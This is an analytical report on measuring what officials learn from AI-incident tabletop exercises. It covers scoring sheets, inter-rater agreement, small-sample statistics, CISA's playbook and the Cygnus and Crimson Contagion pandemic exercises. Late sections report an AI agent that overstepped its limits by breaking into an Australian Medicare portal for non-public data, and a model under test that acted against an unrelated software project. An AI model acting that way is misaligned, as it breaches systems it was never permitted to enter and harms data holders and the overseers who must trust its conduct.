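The doctors in Sena and colleagues' study show why organisers should worry about false confidence. An official who doesn't know which agency leads will probably ask someone, but after a good session the same official may feel sure of a wrong answer and not ask. AI exercises add to this risk because the scriptwriter has invented much of what participants see. A player who watched a fictional agent obey a shutdown order may become more confident, without good reason, that the next agent will obey too.

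Confidence can also be useful when people have earned it. The best evidence on this comes from the Manchester Arena attack of 22 May 2017, in which a suicide bomber killed 22 people. Two months earlier, the city's health services had held a tabletop exercise and then a functional exercise, both using a new plan for dividing casualties among hospitals. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who responded to that year's attacks, 79 of them in Manchester.

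| | Took part in an exercise (36) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Said their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |

The only statistically significant difference was that people who had taken part in the exercises felt better trained. They didn't rate their own performance or the clarity of their roles significantly higher. Skryabina and colleagues suggest that experience and help from coworkers may explain the lack of other differences. Some participants said that coworkers who had missed the exercises benefited from working alongside those who had attended, which would shrink the difference between the groups even if the exercises had helped.

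The interviews contain stronger evidence that behaviour changed. One member of staff kept space in the operating theatres free for patients with head injuries because of what they had learned in the exercise. Another said that the health services wouldn't have used the new plan that night without the confidence they had gained from the functional exercise. Part of the benefit therefore came from testing the plan, which could have helped the hospitals even if individual staff had learned little.

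Of the 28 respondents who had attended the functional exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended the tabletop. But the tabletop was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had hands-on roles, so it may have helped people who weren't in the sample.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings by calling them "strong objective evidence", because the ratings and interviews are both self-reported. Nobody compared how quickly or how well the two groups treated patients. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to collect many cases, so better evidence would be hard to get. Serious AI incidents are also too rare, so organisers will mostly have to measure knowledge and decisions.

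### Scoring what people do

An evaluator can check whether somebody says when the 72 hours start and cites the Act, but can't score an item like "understands the reporting rules". The sheet below is an invented example for the New York exercise.

| Action | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out about other sites | Nobody asks the developer | Someone asks after the call from Buffalo | Someone asks before the call |
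| Shares the employee's message | The official never shares it | Shares it after the lawyer phones | Shares it before the lawyer phones |
| Starts the 72-hour clock | The group picks no time | Picks a time without a legal basis | Picks a time and cites the Act |
| Warns other hospitals | No agency takes the job | An agency takes it but sets no time | An agency takes it and sets a time |

Organisers should write the scoring sheet before the session, or they will be tempted to give points for whatever the group did well. Two evaluators then score the group without conferring until both have finished. If they disagree about whether an agency "took the job", the sheet's wording probably needs work.

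Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is. Suppose a longer sheet has 20 yes-or-no items, each evaluator ticks 15, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who each ticked 15 items at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, because both would tick an item with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and neither would with probability 0.25 × 0.25. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

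κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.47 is low enough that the evaluators should discuss their disagreements and rewrite the vaguest items before anyone relies on the scores.

Timing can show what delayed a group, which a score leaves out. For the hospital warning, an evaluator can note when the inject arrives, when someone first suggests a warning and when the group decides who will send it. If these happen at 0, 4 and 29 minutes, the group noticed the danger quickly but spent 25 minutes working out who was responsible, so more training in spotting danger wouldn't help. Evaluators should read the times alongside the scores, since a group can also make a bad decision quickly.

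### Questions, second scenarios and follow-up

If participants answer the same questions before and after the training, a change in their scores can't be due to one set being harder. But people remember the questions, and some will look up the answers during breaks. Organisers can instead write two versions, giving half the participants version A before the training and version B after, and the other half the reverse. Any difference in difficulty then roughly cancels out.

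Evaluators also need to match each person's answers across surveys. In *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise*, researchers surveyed participants in a Kenyan and Tanzanian exercise again three years later. The first survey had 121 responses and the second had 57, but both were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone's view had changed. A private code that each participant could remember would have let them match the answers without revealing names.

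Asking "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" after each question is an easy way to catch false confidence. In an invented case, 8 of 15 officials (53%) know before the session who can order a cloud company to cut off a server, and the group's average confidence is 55%. Afterwards, 8 still know, but average confidence is 85%. The officials began with a fair idea of how much they knew and ended up badly overconfident, yet a feedback form would probably have made the session look like a great success.

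To measure how well participants make decisions, organisers can run a second scenario with the same underlying problem in a different setting. Scott and colleagues had teams repeat an identical disaster scenario after watching a video of their first attempt. At least half the teams met 23 of the 34 performance objectives the first time and 31 the second time. That is a large improvement, but the teams knew what was coming. An official who has learned that the ventilation agent runs in three hospitals will ask about hospitals if the scenario is repeated.

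A second scenario for New York could have an AI agent running the lifts in an office tower. The developer again knows of other buildings with the same agent and mentions them only if asked. An official who asks has learned something that applies beyond the first scenario. Half the groups should start with the lifts and half with the hospitals, in case one scenario is easier.

A follow-up test should then measure how much participants retain, because a test on the last day of a course can't detect a later decline. In another study that Delbene and colleagues review, 60 nursing students learned disaster response either through a game or by discussing cases. Between one week and one month after the course, practical performance fell sharply among those who had discussed cases, while those who had played the game showed no statistically significant fall.

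Not everyone completes the questionnaires, though. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, only 30 of 52 participants completed them both before and after the session, and the share would probably be lower after several months. A five-minute phone call may work better than another form. Three months after the session, a caller could ring the duty official without warning, make clear that this is a test, and say that a developer has just reported losing control of a model. The caller would note whom the official would contact, in what order, and whether the official can find the right phone number.

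### A study that used emails and computer logs

Evaluators are expensive and miss things. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, tested whether the records participants leave behind could replace some of the evaluators' work. They studied 76 learners in 23 teams across five exercises, each lasting about 90 minutes. Four of the exercises were part of a university course in the Czech Republic, and the fifth took place at an event in Estonia with teams from universities and vocational schools and one team of educators.

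The teams played an organisation's cyber incident response staff. They used INJECT, a browser-based platform that delivered the injects, provided simulated tools, let teams email fictional colleagues and outsiders, and recorded every action with a precise time. Each exercise had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address. The researchers wanted to know what predicted whether a team would complete them.

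Three people first sorted the emails independently by the kind of thinking in them, using Bloom's taxonomy. The taxonomy ranks mental work from remembering a fact up to analysing a problem, judging what to do and creating something new. For example, asking for two days of access logs counts as applying a known step, while asking whether to inform the national cyber agency calls for judgement. Agreement among the three was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of 0.64.

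The researchers then compared the level each milestone required with the highest level in the team's emails about it. A match scored 0, a neighbouring level 1 and anything further away 2. Each extra point multiplied the odds of completing the milestone by 0.65. A team with a 75% chance at a score of 0 would have about a 66% chance at 1 and 56% at 2. Once the researchers took the mismatch into account, the level of the emails didn't predict success, so writing sophisticated emails didn't help a team that needed to do something simple.

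This effect was real but small. The email levels and the mismatch together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The scoring also has a weakness, because the researchers gave the worst mismatch score to the 68 cases (20% of the total) that had no email to sort. Most of these were simple tasks, such as blocking an address, that didn't require an email.

A second analysis tried to predict success from several kinds of data and tested the model on teams it hadn't been trained on. It measured performance with AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen completed milestone a higher score than a randomly chosen missed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

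| Data used | AUC on the test teams |
|---|---|
| Levels of thinking in the emails | 0.54 |
| Wording of the emails and logs | 0.73 |
| Counts and timings, such as how fast teams replied | 0.73 |
| Wording, counts and timings together | 0.80 |
| All of the above | 0.80 |

The hand-sorted levels of thinking predicted barely better than guessing and added nothing to the other predictors. But most of the strongest predictors came from a numerical representation of the emails' wording, and a facilitator can't use those numbers to tell a team what to improve. Borchers and colleagues therefore suggest using the automatic data to spot teams in trouble and the levels of thinking to work out why.

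The study doesn't show that participants learned anything, because it didn't test their knowledge before or after. Teams that completed every milestone may already have known how. The results are correlations from one platform, and most participants were students. The study also left out what team members said to each other, and discussion makes up most of a tabletop exercise for officials.

Organisers can still use part of the method without any modelling. If groups have to send their warnings and requests by email, the organisers automatically get the exact wording and time of each one. A request for logs that names the system, the dates and a deadline is much better evidence than an evaluator's note that the group "wanted more information".

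### What fifteen people can show

Small groups are a problem even for well-designed measures. In a hypothetical example, 15 officials each name the agency that should lead in an AI incident, before and after a session.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 2 | 15 |

The number of correct answers rises from 10 to 13 out of 15, or from 67% to 87%, but all the evidence of change comes from only five people, of whom four improved and one got worse. The other ten were either right both times or wrong both times.

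An exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the session had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way. The five changes then have 32 equally likely outcomes. At least four people improve in six of them, and at least four get worse in another six. The p-value is therefore 12/32, or 0.375.

The session may still have worked. With only five changes, the test could hardly have shown that it did, because even if all five people had improved, p would have been 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

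Repeating the session helps. The table shows what happens if every run gives the same result.

| Sessions | Officials | Improved | Got worse | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 60 | 16 | 4 | 0.012 |

These p-values are somewhat too low because people in the same session influence each other. If one well-informed official announces the right answer, four colleagues may change theirs at once, which is really one event rather than four. It therefore helps to check that the gain appears in most sessions and doesn't come from a single good one.

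Pooling also can't rule out other causes of improvement, such as a news story about the lead agency. Organisers can check for these by inviting 60 officials, training half in March and half in June, and giving everyone the questions at the start and end of March. If the June group improves as much as the March group, the session probably didn't cause the improvement.

Results from several sessions can be pooled only if the sessions are alike. Suppose the organisers decide after two runs that the story is confusing and add a briefing slide that names the lead agency. Almost everyone in the next two runs then identifies the agency correctly. The pooled result looks excellent, but the slide gave away the answer in the later runs, and the discussion may have taught very little. Changing the incident can distort the result in a way that is harder to notice, for example if the new one happens at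 a bank and everybody already knows who supervises banks.

The 52 RAND sessions Girven counts covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each, so there is less data to pool than the total suggests. Organisers who want to improve a scenario as they go can decide in advance to run one version four times, then revise it and report the next four runs separately. They should ask participants the same questions throughout.

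## Turning findings into changed plans

Officials who learn something in an exercise eventually change jobs, and their successors have only the written plan. Changing that plan takes months, and the organisers have already gone back to other work. The process usually has five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | When | What it should produce | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
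| Debrief | Before anyone leaves | The players' own account of what went wrong | Everyone thanks the organisers |
| After-action report | Within about a month | Findings, with the evidence for each | "Communication could be improved" |
| List of corrections | When the agencies have read the report | Changes, each with an owner and a date | The owner is "all agencies" |
| Revised plan | By those dates | New wording that duty staff can find | Duty staff still use the old version |
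| Second exercise | Within a year | Evidence that the new wording works | The new scenario never reaches the part that changed |

American emergency managers call the debrief a *hot wash*. Twenty minutes is enough if each player first writes down one moment when they didn't know what to do. The facilitators and evaluators then meet without the players, because few people will criticise a senior official who is in the room.

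The after-action report often gets vaguer with each draft, because the agencies that did badly usually have a chance to comment on it. Organisers can limit this by attaching the evaluators' timed notes unedited. An agency can then dispute the conclusion that it was slow, but not the note that after 25 minutes nobody had agreed to warn the hospitals.

Vague findings lead to corrections that nobody can check. Here are some invented ones for the New York exercise:

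| Finding | Weak correction | Usable correction |
|---|---|---|
| It took 29 minutes to decide who would warn the hospitals | Improve coordination with the health department | By 30 April, DIGIT's director and the health commissioner sign a one-page agreement on who sends warnings |
| One official kept the employee's message to themselves | Raise awareness of reporting | By 15 April, the head of the reporting team has every public message about a developer sent to two people |
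| Nobody could get the developer's customer list | Seek better information | By 31 May, the chief lawyer says whether any law lets the office demand it, and drafts an amendment if none does |

Someone senior also has to ask about each correction on the day it is due. The second exercise should then use people who weren't in the first, because the original players already know the answer and could succeed without reading the plan.

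### From the CISA exercises to a playbook

CISA completed most of this sequence in seven months. It used material from the June 2024 exercise in Reston to draft a playbook on AI incidents. In September it tested the draft in a second exercise, set in financial services and hosted by the AI company Scale AI. It published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

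Finance was a good setting for the second exercise. A bank that uses another company's AI model has its own regulators and customers, so it may interpret the same instructions differently from the company that built the model.

It is hard to tell how much the exercises changed the text. CISA's page on the series offers the first scenario for download, but it has no after-action report on either exercise and no draft to compare with the final version.

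The playbook covers incidents as well as suspicious activity and weaknesses that haven't caused harm yet. Its checklists ask for the kind of information another organisation would need to protect itself:

- what happened, when, and how the company noticed
- which AI models, data and other systems are involved
- technical traces that others could search for
- who else may be affected, and what the company has done so far
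- how widely CISA may pass the information on

Companies use the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of labels, to mark who may see the information they share, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). CISA analyses what it receives and combines it with other reports. It can then warn likely victims, publish advice or help coordinate the release of a fix, but it says only that it "may take" these actions, so a company that reports an incident isn't guaranteed any of them.

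Companies don't have to do any of this. Unless some other law requires a report, they can report late, leave out their customers or say nothing. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, for example against antitrust claims, but Congress keeps extending it for short periods, so a cautious lawyer would check whether it was in force that day before letting anyone send the email.

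A voluntary system suits the companies that came to the exercises, because they were willing to talk and needed to know whom to call, but it is much less effective with companies that would rather wait before talking.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates to the playbook but left office six days after its launch. CISA doesn't appear to have published a revised edition since, or an account of anyone using the playbook in a real incident. Companies usually report incidents in confidence, so it may have been used without any public record. The upkeep isn't encouraging, though, because on its page about the exercises CISA still describes the playbook as something it is going to write, under a slightly different title.

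In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for CISA to add AI to a different set of playbooks, the ones federal agencies follow when responding to incidents and vulnerabilities.

CISA therefore completed the fourth step, but there is no public sign of the fifth, which would require giving the published playbook to people who had no part in writing it. For example, an organiser could tell a bank's night shift that the bank's AI model is leaking customer data, hand them the playbook, and see whether they send CISA a usable report within an hour.

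### Two pandemic exercises

Exercise Cygnus is the best-known British case of a warning that officials recorded but mostly did not act on. In October 2016, about 950 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England concluded in its report that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and it listed 22 lessons. For instance, participants doubted that social care could look after all the patients hospitals planned to discharge early.

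By June 2020, the government had finished work on 8 of the 22 lessons, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It had set up a board to do the work, but the board's staff were needed elsewhere when the government began preparing to leave the EU without a deal. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the Cabinet Office had assigned 56 of the 94 full-time-equivalent staff in its emergency planning secretariat to those preparations.

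Some of the work helped. Officials drafted an emergency bill after Cygnus, and the government drew on it for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. A draft bill can go unused for three years and still be useful, whereas spare capacity in care homes costs money every year.

Implementing all 22 lessons from the exercise wouldn't have made the UK ready for COVID-19. The exercise began in the seventh week of the fictional pandemic, when infection was already widespread, so players had little reason to ask how the country might have contained it.

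The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services led 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals through a simulated influenza pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The department's draft after-action report of October 2019 described confusion over which federal agency did what, a lack of funding for the response, and a supply chain that couldn't produce enough protective equipment. In March 2020, during the real pandemic, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

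The British government had more than three years to act on its exercise's findings, but the American draft was only about five months old when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. People often cite the two exercises together as ignored warnings, which obscures this difference. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in five months, though officials could have agreed in writing who would lead. Organisers should list corrections like that first, because they can be done within weeks.

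Neither government published its report promptly. The British report came out in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it, and the American one was leaked in March 2020. If legislators can't see the list of corrections, they can't ask why a deadline was missed. A government can publish the list without the parts that would help an attacker.

### The Medicare breach

In 2026 governments also had real AI incidents to compare with the findings of exercises. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent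 had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament and lets readers see how the time was spent.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
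| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 9 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the breach while checking old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. It wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

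A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days, but it would not have affected the 54 days before that. Because nobody was hurt, New York's RAISE Act probably wouldn't have required a report unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes.

The government accounted for the last nine days of the delay, which are the easiest to shorten. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email on Friday afternoon. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted the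 company for details on 22 September.

OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", and the inbox was a reasonable place to report one. The staff who read the email checked that the flaw was real and fixed it, as a vulnerability team should. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had used the flaw to break in, and that called for people outside the technical team. Services Australia could write a rule in an afternoon that any message from an AI developer about its own model's conduct goes to the national coordinator within an hour, without waiting for confirmation.

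The official review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, reached a similar view of the delay. It found that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious cyber activity, but hadn't designed them to recognise a novel incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early.

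Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes an earlier official warning to Services Australia, a 2024 audit that found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" and raised doubts about whether it could keep its services running after a major breach. The agency accepted the recommendations. The audit is not comparable to Cygnus because the Medicare portal case tested a different weakness, how fast the agency could recognise and pass on a problem.

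#### Eighteen recommendations

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It first released only the recommendations, but the review itself has since become public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations, which are rather weak as corrections. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so a department could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reporting, including of near misses, for example by protecting companies that report. Recommendation 8 does name a responsible department, the Attorney-General's, which is to consider criminal penalties and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations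 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date.

Ministers promised more than the recommendations required. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying the government "rapidly". The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people who would test the models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The same question is worth asking about any list of corrections.

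The government started some work sooner, ordering departments in late September to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The review may prevent some break-ins, but it won't reduce delays in reading emails.

Services Australia was also one of the agencies that worked on the review. It had to be involved because it held the records, but its involvement creates the same pressure as when agencies comment on an after-action report. The reviewers bluntly called OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but on the government's side they mostly blamed the design of its procedures.

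### The British test

In July 2026, a month after the Medicare breach, a government body was itself responsible for the conditions in which a model caused trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to develop the FlowGPT sessions, was testing an Anthropic model with internet access when the model acted against a real software project unrelated to the institute. The institute says that no harm resulted, and both it and Anthropic published analyses in October.

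Responsibility is harder to assign here than in Australia. Anthropic trained the model, but the test ran with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The people who maintained the software hadn't agreed to take part.

In Australia a company had to notify a government, but in a case like the British one, a government body has to notify private individuals, who may live in another country, and perhaps everyone who uses their software. An exercise on this would need someone to play a software maintainer who wants to know what happened and whom to hold responsible. It would also need a minister whose usual adviser on AI incidents works for the institute that ran the test. The players could start by deciding who calls the maintainer, how soon, and who should investigate, given that the institute's staff have the best access to the records but aren't independent.

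### What the exercises had anticipated

The exercises had pointed to some of these problems in advance.

| Problem in 2026 | Had exercises pointed to it? |
|---|---|
| Australia relied on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done | Yes. Players in the FlowGPT and Robot Insurgency sessions also depended on developers |
| Australian officials didn't know how seriously to take the incident | Yes. The FlowGPT and Malaysian exercises both found that thresholds were missing |
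| Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready | Partly. Players discussed what to tell the public, but the published accounts don't mention a company speaking first |
| OpenAI took up to 54 days to document its own agent's break-in | No. The scenarios start once somebody has noticed a problem |
| The warning sat in an inbox | No. In a tabletop, the facilitator hands each message to the right person |
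| A government test affected an outsider | No. The published scenarios don't include one |

A functional test costs almost nothing and can show whether anyone is checking an inbox, which a tabletop exercise can't. Organisers send a realistic report, marked as an exercise, to the public address at three in the morning and record when it reaches someone who can act on it.

OpenAI had taken part in CISA's Reston exercise almost exactly two years before the breach. That session helped companies find contacts in American agencies, and the OpenAI staff who attended may not have been the ones who wrote to Australia. Contacts in one government don't help a company much with another, which is a good reason to include foreign agencies in these exercises.

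Two incidents can't show that the exercises predict real crises, even if some of the findings match closely. Late warnings and confusion about who should act are common in all kinds of emergencies. If each of six familiar gaps appeared in 70% of serious incidents, someone who had never watched an exercise could list all six and expect about four to appear in the next incident. Both incidents also became public because the organisations involved disclosed them, and both did little direct damage, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how a government would handle an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency.

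Australia had tested its procedures for malicious cyber activity but still took nine days to tell the prime minister's office about an incident. That delay doesn't show whether rehearsing helps, because the practice may not have carried over to an unfamiliar incident, or the delay might have been longer without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare agencies that had rehearsed with similar ones that hadn't, over many incidents. An agency can start collecting that evidence by writing down after each exercise how many hours it expects each step to take, then checking those estimates against its next real incident.
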